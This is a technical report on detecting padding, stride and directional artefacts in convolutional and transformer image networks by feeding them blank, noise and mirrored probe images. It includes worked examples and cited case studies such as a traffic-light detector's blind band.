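# Probing the Internals of Image-Recognition Networks for Bias and Artefacts

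## What internal probing looks for, and why it uses artificial images

An image-recognition network is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and computes a score for each thing the picture might show. Training adjusts its weights, often millions of numbers, until the scores match the labels on a large collection of photographs. The developer then measures its accuracy on a test set of photographs kept out of training. A network can pass that test and still have flaws, such as responding weakly to objects near the top edge or recognising cows by the grass around them.

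Internal probing looks for such flaws in the values that the network computes as it turns pixels into scores. In this kind of inspection, called an internal audit, the inspector feeds in a probe image, an artificial input such as a uniform grey square or random noise, and compares the internal activity with what a sound network would produce. The inspector later uses natural images, meaning ordinary photographs, to check whether a finding matters.

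### The parts of an image network

Most image networks follow one of two designs. The older is the convolutional network, whose layers contain small grids of weights called kernels, often 3×3. Each kernel slides across the layer's input, and at each location the layer multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and sums the products (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). The layer usually adds a constant, called the bias term, and then applies a simple non-linear step such as setting negative values to zero. Each kernel produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, which forms one channel of the layer's output. A colour photograph has three channels, and a deep layer's output may have several hundred.

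Two further settings matter for everything that follows. The stride is the number of positions a kernel moves at each step, so a stride of 2 roughly halves the height and width of the map. Padding is a border of added values, usually zeros, that allows a kernel to be centred on the outermost pixels. Without it the maps shrink: in an example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, ten layers of 5×5 kernels cut a 240×240 image to 200×200 and lose 30% of it. Along one axis, the output size is

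o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

where i is the input size, p the padding on each side, k the kernel size, s the stride, and the brackets mean rounding down. The rounding has a side effect. With a 3×3 kernel, a stride of 2 and one pixel of padding, inputs five and six pixels wide both give an output three wide. For the six-pixel input, the kernel covers the padding on the left and never reaches the padding on the right.

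The last layers of a classifier combine the final feature maps into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

The vision transformer works differently. In the original design, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced, the network cuts the image into square patches of, for instance, 16×16 pixels. A 224×224 image gives 196 of them. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector called a token, and an additional class token gathers information for the output scores. The tokens then pass through layers of attention, in which each token takes up a weighted average of information from all the tokens:

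Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A query, a key and a value vector, each of length d, are computed from each token and form its rows in Q, K and V. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more of that other token's value it receives. The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one.

This formula does not depend on a patch's position. *Active Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that attention alone is permutation-equivariant, meaning that shuffling the tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. Designers therefore supply a positional encoding. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add a learned vector to each token at the start. A newer method, RoPE, rotates the queries and keys at each layer so that their match depends on relative position.

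### Bias, artefacts and where they come from

Bias here means a systematic tendency to respond to something irrelevant to the task, such as position, direction, background or camera. It is unrelated to the bias terms in a layer. An artefact is a pattern in the internal activity that comes from the architecture, the training or the input processing rather than the content of the image. An artefact can be harmless. For example, a bright line along the top of a feature map is an artefact, but the network also has a positional bias if the line lowers the scores of objects in that area.

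Such flaws have at least four sources. One is the network's architecture. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) traced a traffic-light detector's misses to lines that zero padding had produced in its feature maps. Another is the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and made reasonable predictions from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

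Image processing can be at fault too. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares each product photograph with defect-free ones. When they replaced the image-resizing method with a better one that smooths out jagged edges, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. The detector had been relying on fine-grained detail that the better method removed.

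Finally, the inspection method can itself produce a spurious finding. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied whether encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector of features, retain traces of the camera. They masked the middle of each photograph so that its subject would not reveal the camera. In a revised version of the study, they corrected the procedure by giving every encoder the same crop and applying the mask after cropping. If the mask is applied first, encoders that crop differently keep different amounts of visible picture, so differences between their results may be partly due to cropping.

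These sources can leave similar traces. In the 2021 workshop paper *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found lopsided kernels they could attribute to padding, but they warned that lopsidedness may also reflect the data, such as the dominant vertical strokes in handwriting. They advise examining the dataset and comparing kernels under different settings before assigning a cause.

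### Why test accuracy can miss these flaws

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so any cue that works in training also works in the test. To demonstrate this, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to distinguish stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and location. At least three rules fit the original data (shape, number of white pixels, and location), and a test set that preserves all three patterns can't show which one the network learned.

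Geirhos and colleagues add that the design of a convolutional network prevents it from using the location shortcut. That claim is probably too strong, because padding can introduce information about position into the feature maps.

Kauffmann and colleagues found the same problem in medical images. They merged 2,597 chest X-rays from an older collection with 535 from a newer COVID-19 collection and trained a classifier on features from PubMedCLIP, an existing medical encoder. Test accuracy, balanced across the two classes, was 88.6%. The classifier labelled all the older images correctly, but on the newer collection its balanced accuracy was 75.2% and it flagged 40% of the COVID-negative images as positive. An analysis of the encoder showed that it treated COVID-positive scans as similar partly because of text printed on them.

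Breaking down accuracy by collection also exposes this failure, but someone must first know or suspect that the collection matters, just as someone had to think of location to run the star-and-moon test. An internal audit is attractive because it can reveal a flaw that nobody had thought to test for.

### Reasoning from a known symmetry

It is hard to know what a network's internal activity should look like. In the feature map of a street scene, a bright horizontal line might be an artefact or a kerb. Artificial images avoid this problem because the inspector can choose one for which the form of the correct response is known.

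Let x be an image, T a transformation such as a shift or a flip, and f the part of the network from the input to the layer under inspection. The network is equivariant to T if, for every image,

f(Tx) = T′f(x)

so that transforming the image and then computing the response gives the same result as computing the response and then transforming it. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, point out that T and T′ need not be the same operation. In a layer with a stride of 2, for instance, moving the image by two pixels moves the feature map by one. When T′ leaves the response alone, the network is invariant to T, and for many tasks that is the ideal for the output scores.

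Now choose an image that T does not change, so that Tx = x. Then

T′f(x) = f(Tx) = f(x)

The first step is equivariance, and the second holds because Tx and x are the same image. The response must therefore be unchanged under T′. Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020), in *Finding symmetry-breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, prove this as a form of Curie's principle, the idea in physics that an asymmetry in the effects must already be present in the causes. In their experiment, a rotation-equivariant network quickly learned to move the corners of a rectangle into a square, but it could not learn the reverse with any amount of training, because nothing in a square distinguishes one orientation of the rectangle from the other. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, restate the result as a lemma that the output has at least the symmetry of the input.

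If a symmetric image produces an asymmetric response, auditors can conclude that the network is not equivariant and that the asymmetry cannot have come from the image. A symmetric response to one symmetric image does not prove that the network is equivariant on others. For example, if a blank image leaves a layer entirely inactive, that layer passes without being tested.

Shifting a blank image, in which every pixel has the same value, changes nothing if the pixels that leave one side re-enter at the other. Convolution commutes with shifts "up to edge-effects", in Cohen and Welling's phrase, so every feature map should be constant apart from those effects. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024) makes the same reservation about the finite size of the input.

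Zero padding can create a frame in a feature map even when the input image is blank. If the image is all zeros, the padding in the first layer is indistinguishable from it, so a feature map there is constant and equal to its bias term, say 0.5. If the next layer has a 3×3 kernel of ones and a bias term of zero, it adds nine values of 0.5 in the interior and gets 4.5. Along an edge, three of the nine positions are padding, so the sum is 3. In a corner, five are padding, so the sum is 2.

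In a vision transformer, a blank image produces identical patch tokens before the model adds the positional encoding. Without that encoding, the tokens would stay identical through every layer, so any variation between them originates in the encoding. This variation is not automatically a flaw, since the designers supplied position on purpose, but it becomes one when position overrides content. *INSID3* (Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues, 2026) reports that in DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, features from the left side of one image tend to match features from the left side of an unrelated one.

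**A mirrored image under flips.** Joining the left half of a photograph to its own reflection gives an image that does not change when flipped horizontally. Predicting the response takes more care than with shifts, because a kernel that responds to dark-to-bright edges will respond on only one side of a symmetric object, and this is not a defect. Cohen and Welling's analysis of rotations also applies to flips. If a network has learned transformed copies of its kernels, the stack of feature maps is equivariant even though the individual maps are not. T′ then mirrors every map and swaps each channel with the channel that has the mirrored kernel. Averaging over the channels cancels the swap, so the mean feature map should be mirror-symmetric.

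This test is weaker than the blank one, though, because the architecture does not force kernels to come in mirrored pairs. A lopsided mean map may come from padding that the kernels use on one side only, as with the six-pixel input above, from training data with a preferred direction, or from a harmless lack of pairing.

**Noise.** A single noise image isn't symmetric, but a shifted version is as likely to occur as the original, so the average response over many samples should be as uniform as the response to a blank image. In *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, Alsallakh and colleagues average over both channels and noise images so that the random patterns average out and recurring artefacts remain.

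### What each probe image can reveal

Some probe images do not rely on symmetry. Averaged images show what a classifier's decisions have in common. Synthesised images, made by feature visualisation, show what activates a chosen unit (a channel, neuron or learned direction in a layer).

| Probe image | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Padding and stride artefacts; position signals in tokens | Reliance on grass, text or any other content |
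| Noise, averaged over many samples | Position patterns that persist whatever the pixel values | Preferences for particular objects or backgrounds |
| Mirrored | Left–right bias, including bias that appears only with realistic content | Flaws that are themselves symmetric, such as equal weakness at both edges |
| Averaged (for example, noise images sorted by the classifier's answer) | The rough template behind a class score, including expected position | Cues whose place varies from image to image, which averaging blurs |
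| Synthesised | A spurious feature, such as a background texture, that excites a unit | How often the feature occurs in photographs or changes an answer |

An inspector can also combine types, for instance by placing one object on a blank background to see whether the response to it changes with location.

### Probe images and linear readouts

The literature uses "probe" for two different things. In *MAPS* (2026), probing means giving vision models images from a synthetic dataset as input. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), it means fitting a logistic regression to a network's frozen features. This report calls the input images probe images and the fitted models linear readouts. A linear readout is a simple model trained to predict some quantity from the output of a layer inside the network.

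A readout shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network's answers depend on it. Ramos and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the features of 47 encoders. For some encoders trained on paired images and text, the classifiers were more than 80% accurate at identifying which of six JPEG compression settings had been used on an image. A separate experiment with cameras tested whether such traces do any harm. Encoders had to match a photograph to one of the same object taken with a different type of camera. An encoder that succeeded almost every time could drop below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query.

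The two tools also work together. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, trained readouts to predict a patch's position from its token. On ordinary photographs, a readout could predict position from real gradients, such as a sky above a landscape. They therefore used 100 microscope images of materials with no preferred direction, and repeated the measurement on textures and on white noise, where the content carries no information about position.

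## Finding artefacts in convolutional networks with blank and noise images

When a convolutional network responds unevenly to a blank image, the unevenness usually starts at the padding. Alsallakh and colleagues built on their study of the traffic-light detector to develop a routine for finding it.

### The procedure

A layer can compute hundreds of feature maps for one input, too many to examine individually. The routine starts instead with the mean feature map, the average over the layer's channels at each position:

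M(i, j) = (1/C) Σ A_c(i, j)

where A_c(i, j) is the value of channel c at row i and column j, and the sum runs over all C channels. This gives one picture per layer. Patterns that recur in many channels stand out, while patterns peculiar to a few channels fade.

The inspector feeds in a constant or random image, compares the mean maps from the first layer to the last, and looks for lines, grids and checkerboards in them. For the constant image, Alsallakh and colleagues suggest all zeros (usually mid-grey, because networks commonly receive pixel values centred on zero), all white or all black, depending on the dataset and the model. A single random image leaves a grainy pattern in the maps, so the inspector averages the maps over several images.

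The next step is to inspect the individual maps of any suspicious layer. Alsallakh and colleagues did this with DeepLab-V3, a network that assigns a label such as road or pedestrian to every pixel of a street scene. When the input was a zero image, most maps in one late layer were constant, but several had multiple lines across them. The same lines appeared when the input was a photograph. Inspecting individual maps can also reveal artefacts that are missing from the mean map, because an artefact that brightens the border in some channels and darkens it in others can cancel out in the average.

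Finally, the inspector places one object on a blank background. In DeepLab-V3, a single small shape produced nine evenly spaced bright areas in that late layer. The spacing matched the layer's dilation, which is the distance between the positions a kernel reads. A 3×3 kernel with a dilation of 12, for example, reads nine positions 12 apart, so one bright spot affects the output in nine places. The inspector can then move the object across the image and record the network's score at each location to see whether an artefact in the feature maps changes the answer.

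### How a disturbance spreads from the border

A row of ones shows how padding at the edge comes to affect the middle. Suppose each layer replaces every value with the average of itself and its two neighbours, and zero padding supplies the missing neighbour at the end of the row. After one layer, the end value is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.667, and the rest are still 1. After two layers, the end value is (0 + 0.667 + 1)/3 = 0.556, and the value beside it is (0.667 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.889.

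| Position from the edge | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one layer | 0.667 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After two layers | 0.556 | 0.889 | 1 | 1 |
| After three layers | 0.481 | 0.815 | 0.963 | 1 |

The disturbance moves inwards by one position per layer and deepens at the edge. In general, after L layers with kernels of size k, dilation d and a stride of 1, it reaches L × d × (k − 1)/2 positions from the edge. With a dilation of 2, each value in the table appears twice (0.556, 0.556, 0.889, 0.889 after two layers), which looks like parallel bands in a two-dimensional map.

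Strides also enlarge the affected area, because each position after a layer with a stride of 2 corresponds to twice as many pixels in each direction. Many image classifiers have five such layers, after which one position corresponds to 32 pixels in each direction. On an 8×8 final map, a frame one position wide takes up 28 of the 64 positions. A strided layer can skip the padding on one side, which makes the frame lopsided.

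Checkerboard patterns also come from strides. If a kernel three positions wide moves two positions at a time, neighbouring windows share one position, so every second value counts twice. In two dimensions, some pixels count once, some twice and some four times. A kernel as wide as its stride avoids this. A blank image is a poor test for the imbalance because every window away from the border contains the same values. Moving a small object by one pixel can reveal it.

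Unlike an averaging kernel, trained kernels have negative weights as well as positive ones, and a negative weight that falls on zero padding makes the border brighter instead of darker. The layers between convolutions also affect the artefacts. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard range, affects how strongly the artefacts of different channels add up in the next layer. Alsallakh and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the maps after these layers as well as straight after each convolution.

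### The traffic-light detector

*Mind the Pad* examines a publicly available detector trained on road scenes filmed from a car. The detector uses the SSD design, which scores preset boxes at a grid of locations in a single pass, and takes its feature maps from MobileNet, a small convolutional network. It found a small but visible traffic light in one frame but missed it completely in the next, although the main difference was a slight vertical shift as the car moved forward.

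Alsallakh and colleagues first averaged feature maps from the 11th convolutional layer over the whole test set. The layer's 512 maps feed directly into the part of the detector that finds small objects. One channel responded mostly to the upper half of the scene and another mostly to the road, but both averages contained lines that matched nothing in the scenes.

They then fed in an image of zeros. The first layer's mean map was constant. The second layer's was constant except for a one-pixel border, darker on the left and brighter on the other three sides. In later layers the border thickened into several lines, and from about the eighth layer these lines moved into the interior and resembled those from the road scenes.

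The same zero image also showed how the lines affected the detector's scores. At each of 45 × 80 locations, the detector computes one score for "traffic light" and another for "background". The background score was correctly the higher one everywhere, but the margin varied. In a band near the top, the background score was higher than elsewhere and the traffic-light score was much lower. A real light in that band would need to produce a stronger response to be detected.

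Tests on real scenes confirmed this. A clearly visible light inside the band scored 7%, far below the threshold for reporting a detection. When the researchers shifted the whole scene up or down so that the light left the band, the score became high. They then made images with one traffic light each, at different locations, and plotted the scores as a map. The map showed that the detector failed in exactly the locations predicted from the zero image.

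Next they replaced the zero padding with mirror padding, which fills the border with a reflection of the nearby values. The detector could now find lights in the former blind band. Scores were fairly even across the image apart from a regular ripple, which the researchers attribute to the grid of preset boxes. Finally, they retrained the modified detector using the original procedure and measured its average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between its box and the true box (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) reaches a set threshold.

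| Required overlap | Zero padding | Mirror padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 0.50 | 49.58% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| 0.90 | 0.007% | 0.02% |

### What the case shows about cause

The evidence that padding caused the blind band is strong. If the image is all zeros, padding should first matter in the second layer, which is where the disturbance began, as a frame one pixel wide. The position sweep varied only the object's location. The most persuasive evidence is that changing the padding removed the band, apparently without any change to the weights, since Alsallakh and colleagues describe retraining as a later step.

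The gain from retraining is harder to interpret. The precision figures cover all the traffic lights, not only those in the band, and each setting has only one figure, with no indication of how much it would vary between training runs. The gain is also small when a rough box is enough (about three points at an overlap of 0.20) and larger when the box must fit well. Much of the improvement may therefore come from more accurate boxes rather than from detecting lights that the old detector missed. That would fit the zero-image test, in which the artefacts distorted the predicted boxes as well as the scores.

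A miss after a small shift can come from aliasing as well as padding, as Alsallakh and colleagues note. Aliasing occurs when a layer with a stride skips over fine detail, so that a shift of one pixel changes which values it reads. An aliasing fault should come and go every few pixels throughout the image, whereas a padding fault stays in one place, so a position sweep in small steps should usually tell them apart.

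Lights near the right and bottom borders were still difficult to detect after the change of padding. Alsallakh and colleagues attributed this to the input size, which still caused padding to be applied unevenly. However, object detectors commonly perform worse near image borders, and padding is only one possible reason. *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divided images into five nested zones and measured precision in each. A version of YOLOv5, a popular fast detector, scored 46.7 in the central zone and 36.0 in the outermost. A detector built on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, scored 49.7 and 36.7.

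To test whether position itself made some objects harder to detect, Zheng and colleagues cropped 14,976 objects out of photographs, scaled them to the same size and placed them in a 3×3 grid on a black image of 600×600 pixels. The detector did worst in the middle cell. Objects that came from the middle of photographs were easier to detect than those from near the edges, wherever they were placed in the grid. The researchers conclude that the two groups look different in ways people do not notice. Some of the difference may arise simply because the frame of a photograph often cuts off objects at its edge.

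Training data can also directly make a detector less precise in one part of the image. *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (2023) describes a detector trained on images with no objects centred in the left half. Its precision was 13.1 points lower on the left than on the right.

These findings are consistent with the traffic-light study. Each cell in the black grid was 200 pixels wide, so a narrow blind band would occupy only part of a cell, and a large object could extend well beyond the band. The grid is good evidence against a broad decline from centre to edge, but ruling out a blind spot still requires a fine position sweep. An auditor who finds weak performance near the borders of photographs should run both the blank-image test and a sweep before concluding that padding is the cause.

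### Choosing between constant, noise and single-object images

A constant image is the most sensitive choice under zero padding, because the correct response is exactly flat and even a faint line is visible. It is useless under mirror padding. For the row of ones, a mirrored border supplies another 1, so the edge value is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1. The output is constant, so the same happens in every later layer. This also applies to any other method that fills the border by copying values from the map. With these methods, a flat response results from the design of the test and is not evidence about the network.

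Noise can reveal an effect of mirror padding that a blank image cannot, because the padding repeats some neighbouring values and not others. Suppose the inputs are independent random values with mean zero and variance σ². Away from the edge, the average of three neighbouring values has variance σ²/3. At the edge, mirror padding repeats the end value a, so the average is (2a + b)/3, where b is the value next to a, and the variance is 5σ²/9. Both averages have mean zero, but if the inputs are normally distributed, setting negative averages to zero makes the mean about 29% higher at the edge, because the spread is larger there.

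Averaging maps over noise images leaves some residual grain. With independent samples, the random variation in the average falls with the square root of their number, so 30 images leave about 18% of the variation of one. An artefact weaker than this grain will stay hidden. Alsallakh and colleagues used 30 noise images to check the traffic-light detector under mirror padding and found largely uniform mean maps. This rules out strong lines, but faint ones could still be present.

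The background of a single-object image needs as much thought as the object. In *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022) re-examined an earlier experiment in which a small network was trained to classify whether a red square was to the left of a green one. During training, both squares were in the upper half of the image for one answer and in the lower half for the other. The test reversed this pairing, so a network that relied on vertical position would fail. A network with a wide border of zeros answered 89.24% of the reversed cases correctly on a black background and 4.77% on a grey one.

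Black pixels in that experiment had the value zero, the same as the padding, so the border provided little information about position. A grey background made the border detectable. Lin and colleagues' result shows why it is risky to test on only one background, particularly one that matches the padding.

### Padding methods and unequal pixel influence

Besides creating lines, padding determines how often the network uses each pixel. With a 3×3 kernel and no padding, an interior pixel takes part in nine multiplications and a corner pixel in only one. To see how these differences accumulate over a whole network, Alsallakh and colleagues set every weight to 1 and count the paths from each input pixel to the final convolutional layer. They call the resulting influence map a foveation map, after the fovea, the area of sharpest vision in the human eye.

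Along a single row, an interior pixel has 3 × 3 = 9 paths through two layers with kernels three pixels wide. Without padding, the end pixel has one path, the next has three, and the third has six. After L layers, the end pixel still has one path, while an interior pixel has 3ᴸ. *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?* describes this gap as growing exponentially with depth. Zero padding narrows the gap but doesn't close it. After two layers, the end pixel has five paths and its neighbour has eight. Divided by nine, these give 0.556 and 0.889, the same values as in the row of ones, because the same additions produce both.

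The affected margin widens with depth and dilation. It is twice as wide in ResNet-101 as in ResNet-50, which has half as many of the relevant layers. Using a dilation of 2 throughout a network also doubles the margin. The margin takes up a smaller share of a larger image.

The table shows how many times a 3×3 layer uses a corner pixel under each method, based on the counts that Alsallakh and colleagues derived. *Convolution Can Incur Foveation Effects*, by Yuan, Alsallakh and colleagues, includes an interactive version.

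| Padding method | What lies beyond the border | Uses of a corner pixel (interior: 9) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, so the map shrinks | 1 | Loses much of the outer image |
| Zero | Zeros | 4 | Strongest line artefacts |
| Mirror, edge included | A reflection that repeats the outermost pixels | 9 | Slower than zero padding |
| Mirror, edge excluded | A reflection that starts one pixel further in | 4 | Overuses pixels just inside the border, up to 16 times |
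| Replication | Copies of the outermost pixels | 9 | Overuses the edge if the padding is wider than one pixel |
| Circular | Values from the opposite side | 9 | Joins unrelated parts of the scene |
| Partial convolution | Nothing, but the layer scales up the incomplete sum | 6.25 (weighted) | Rescaling can disturb values at the border |

The traffic-light detector used mirror padding with the edge included. Circular padding suits panoramas, whose left and right sides meet. Distribution padding enlarges the feature map slightly to fill the border. It is the only alternative to zero padding that Alsallakh and colleagues advise against because of artefacts. Repeated resizing causes distortions that grow inwards from the edge.

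Zero padding remains the most common choice partly because it is fast. Alsallakh and colleagues put its speed advantage at up to 50% in training and use. More elaborate schemes need more computation. For example, in *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing*, Niemitalo and Rosenberg (2025) extrapolate each channel's values beyond the border with a fitted linear formula. They list faster ways of solving for its coefficients as future work.

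The choice of padding matters less for classifying whole photographs, where the subject is usually near the middle. Lin and colleagues trained five networks for each combination of design and padding on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ResNet-50 reached 75.7% accuracy with zero padding and 76.1% with circular padding. In EfficientNet, another convolutional design, zero padding did best, at 61.9% against 61.2% for circular. Removing padding altogether lowered accuracy much more, from 74.1% to 62.0% in the older VGG-19 network.

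It is less clear whether a different padding method stops a network from picking up position. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) tested this by training a small network to reconstruct a fixed spatial pattern from the feature maps, and found the most position information with zero padding. When Lin and colleagues repeated this kind of test on five networks per setting, the results varied more between repeats than between padding methods.

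Lin and colleagues proposed a more direct measurement. They cut a smaller image out of each of 480 large satellite images and ran the network on it twice, once with padding at its borders and once with its real surroundings. They measured the effect of padding as the average difference between the two sets of features, relative to the normal variation in the features. In ResNet-50, training raised this effect from 0.09 to 0.82 with zero padding and from 0.03 to 0.70 with mirror padding (edge excluded). They conclude that the pattern comes mainly from training and depends little on the padding method.

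That conclusion may go too far. Their measure averages the size of each difference and ignores its sign, so it stays above zero even if padding causes errors that vary at random from image to image. A mirrored border never exactly matches what lay outside the picture, and a trained network may be more sensitive to the mismatch. The mean maps from noise images keep the sign, so random errors cancel and a fixed pattern remains. Both results can therefore be true. Mirror padding removes most of the fixed lines, but the features near the border still differ from what the real surroundings would have produced.

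### Border artefacts in recent networks

Studies since 2025 have continued to find border effects in convolutional networks, though mostly in tasks other than object detection. In *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025) took a network that labels every pixel and retrained it with partial convolution instead of zero padding. Its average overlap with the correct regions barely changed, from 60.5% to 60.7%, but its labels became more consistent when the image was shifted. The share of pixels that kept their label rose from 95.42% to 98.06%, so the share that changed fell by more than half. Both versions were trained on randomly cropped images, which suggests that varying the position of objects in training does not fully compensate for zero padding.

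Border artefacts can also mislead people who study the inside of a network. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examines a network that models the responses of biological neurons. In one late layer, a group of units responded strongly to every stimulus, so they looked like a distinct type. Padding at the edges of the feature maps had produced this group, and it vanished when the researchers sampled units only from the central regions. They still kept the border units in their main analysis because they considered the artefacts part of how the network normally operates.

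The consequences can be more serious when a network's output feeds into further calculations. *Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* (2025) uses a convolutional network to predict how rock flows in a planet's interior. With zero or replication padding, the network predicted the wrong velocities at the boundaries. When the simulation used these velocities to move heat, the errors grew into false bubbles of hot material that rose quickly and destabilised the result. The researchers switched to separate learned filters for the interior, the edges and the corners.

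## Testing for directional bias with mirrored images and averaged kernels

Padding can disturb one side of a feature map more than the other, and training data can make a network favour one direction. Either may cause the network to respond differently to a car facing left and the same car facing right. A blank image has nothing in it that faces left or right, so an auditor needs to test for this bias with mirrored images and flipped photographs, and to inspect the weights.

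### What a mirrored image can test

A mirrored image is identical to its own flip, so the network computes the same class scores for both, however biased it is. The auditor therefore has to look for asymmetry in the feature maps instead of comparing scores.

A single feature map can be misleading, though. For example, the kernel (−1, 0, 1) subtracts the left neighbour from the right one. Applied to a symmetric bar, 0 0 1 1 0 0, it gives 0 1 1 0 0 0 after the layer sets negative values to zero, so it responds only to the bar's left edge. The mirrored kernel (1, 0, −1) gives 0 0 0 1 1 0. Neither map is symmetric, but they are mirror images of each other, and their average, 0 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 0, is symmetric. A fair test therefore compares the mean feature map with its flip, or each kernel's map with the flip of the mirrored kernel's map.

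Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, found the partners by copying a trained network, flipping every kernel in the copy, and matching the channels of the two networks by how similarly they responded to the training images. One of their networks, a small VGG11, was trained with a penalty for giving different scores to an image and its flip. In its first layer, nearly every kernel was either symmetric or had a mirrored twin. In deeper layers, if a kernel applies weights to channel A, its twin must apply the mirrored weights to A's partner. A search for flipped kernels that didn't also swap their input channels would miss pairs.

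To test how complete the pairing is, Bökman and Kahl used the same matching to average each network's weights with those of its flipped copy, then corrected the scale of each channel. Averaging changes nothing if every kernel has an exact twin, but otherwise it lowers accuracy. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the relative loss in accuracy was 4.0% after ordinary training with randomly flipped images and 0.19% with the added penalty. These are averages over about 20 networks per setting, and the difference is many times the spread between networks. However, the matching sometimes paired the wrong channels in networks that had exact pairs by design.

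Missing twins are not necessarily a defect. Bökman and Kahl point out that if an important feature appears in both orientations in every image, detecting one orientation is enough. For cats seen from the front, a network that detects the left ear would not need a detector for the right ear. The feature maps would be lopsided, but the network would still give the same answers for flipped photographs.

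### Testing the output with flipped pairs

An ordinary photograph and its flip contain different pixels, so they can test the output. The relative invariance error is

E = ‖Φ(x) − Φ(τx)‖ / (½‖Φ(x)‖ + ½‖Φ(τx)‖)

where Φ(x) is the list of class scores for photograph x, τx is the flipped photograph, and ‖·‖ is the length of the list treated as a vector. Suppose a two-class network gives scores of (4, 1) to a photograph and (3, 2) to its flip. The difference has length 1.41 and the average length is 3.86, so E is 0.37, although the answer is the same both times. It is worth counting changed answers as well.

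Bökman and Kahl measured an error of 0.228 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a standard recipe. That recipe already included random flipping, so training on flipped images does not by itself make a network's scores invariant. With the penalty added, the error fell to 0.070 and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.4%.

Bökman and Kahl also tried flipping all the kernels and leaving the photographs alone. If padding and strides affect both sides equally, this has the same effect as flipping the photographs, so it should barely change the accuracy of a network trained on both orientations. The accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 74.6%. The accuracy of another ResNet-50, whose features were learned without labels, rose from 70.4% to 71.2%. They trace the discrepancy to the input size of 224×224 pixels.

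### How uneven padding arises

In the earlier six-pixel example, a layer with 3×3 kernels, a stride of 2 and one pixel of padding missed the padding on the right. Whether this happens depends on the width of the map. A map i pixels wide becomes i + 2 pixels wide after padding. If the kernel is applied at o positions along a row, it covers 2(o − 1) + 3 = 2o + 1 columns.

A map 56 pixels wide becomes 58 pixels wide after padding, and the kernel fits at 28 positions, covering 57 columns and missing the last. A map 57 pixels wide becomes 59 pixels wide, and the kernel fits at 29 positions, covering all 59 columns. The same applies to height, where the unused row is at the bottom. In general, a layer uses its padding evenly when i + 2p − k is divisible by the stride s.

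Even a symmetric kernel gives an asymmetric result when this condition fails. Suppose a kernel adds the three values it covers. The symmetric row 1 2 3 3 2 1 then gives 3, 8, 6, while the row 1 2 3 4 3 2 1, which is one value longer, gives 3, 9, 9, 3.

A ResNet reduces the size of its maps five times:

| Layer | Kernel and padding | 224-pixel input | 225-pixel input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7×7, padding 3 | 224 → 112 | 225 → 113 |
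| Max pooling (keeps the largest value in each window) | 3×3, padding 1 | 112 → 56 | 113 → 57 |
| First later convolution with stride 2 | 3×3, padding 1 | 56 → 28 | 57 → 29 |
| Second | 3×3, padding 1 | 28 → 14 | 29 → 15 |
| Third | 3×3, padding 1 | 14 → 7 | 15 → 8 |

Each of the five layers needs an odd input size to use the padding on every side. A 224-pixel image gives all five an even size, so they ignore the padding on the right and at the bottom, whereas a 225-pixel image avoids this at every layer. Alsallakh and colleagues show in *Mind the Pad* that an image size works for all five layers when it is one more than a multiple of 32, such as 193, 225 or 257. VGG networks shrink their maps with unpadded 2×2 pooling, so a multiple of 32, such as 224, is right for them.

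A mirrored image made by joining a 112-pixel half to its reflection is 224 pixels wide, and a ResNet will produce lopsided maps from it whatever its kernels look like. Adding a central column between the halves makes the image 225 pixels wide and removes this effect, so any remaining asymmetry must come from the weights.

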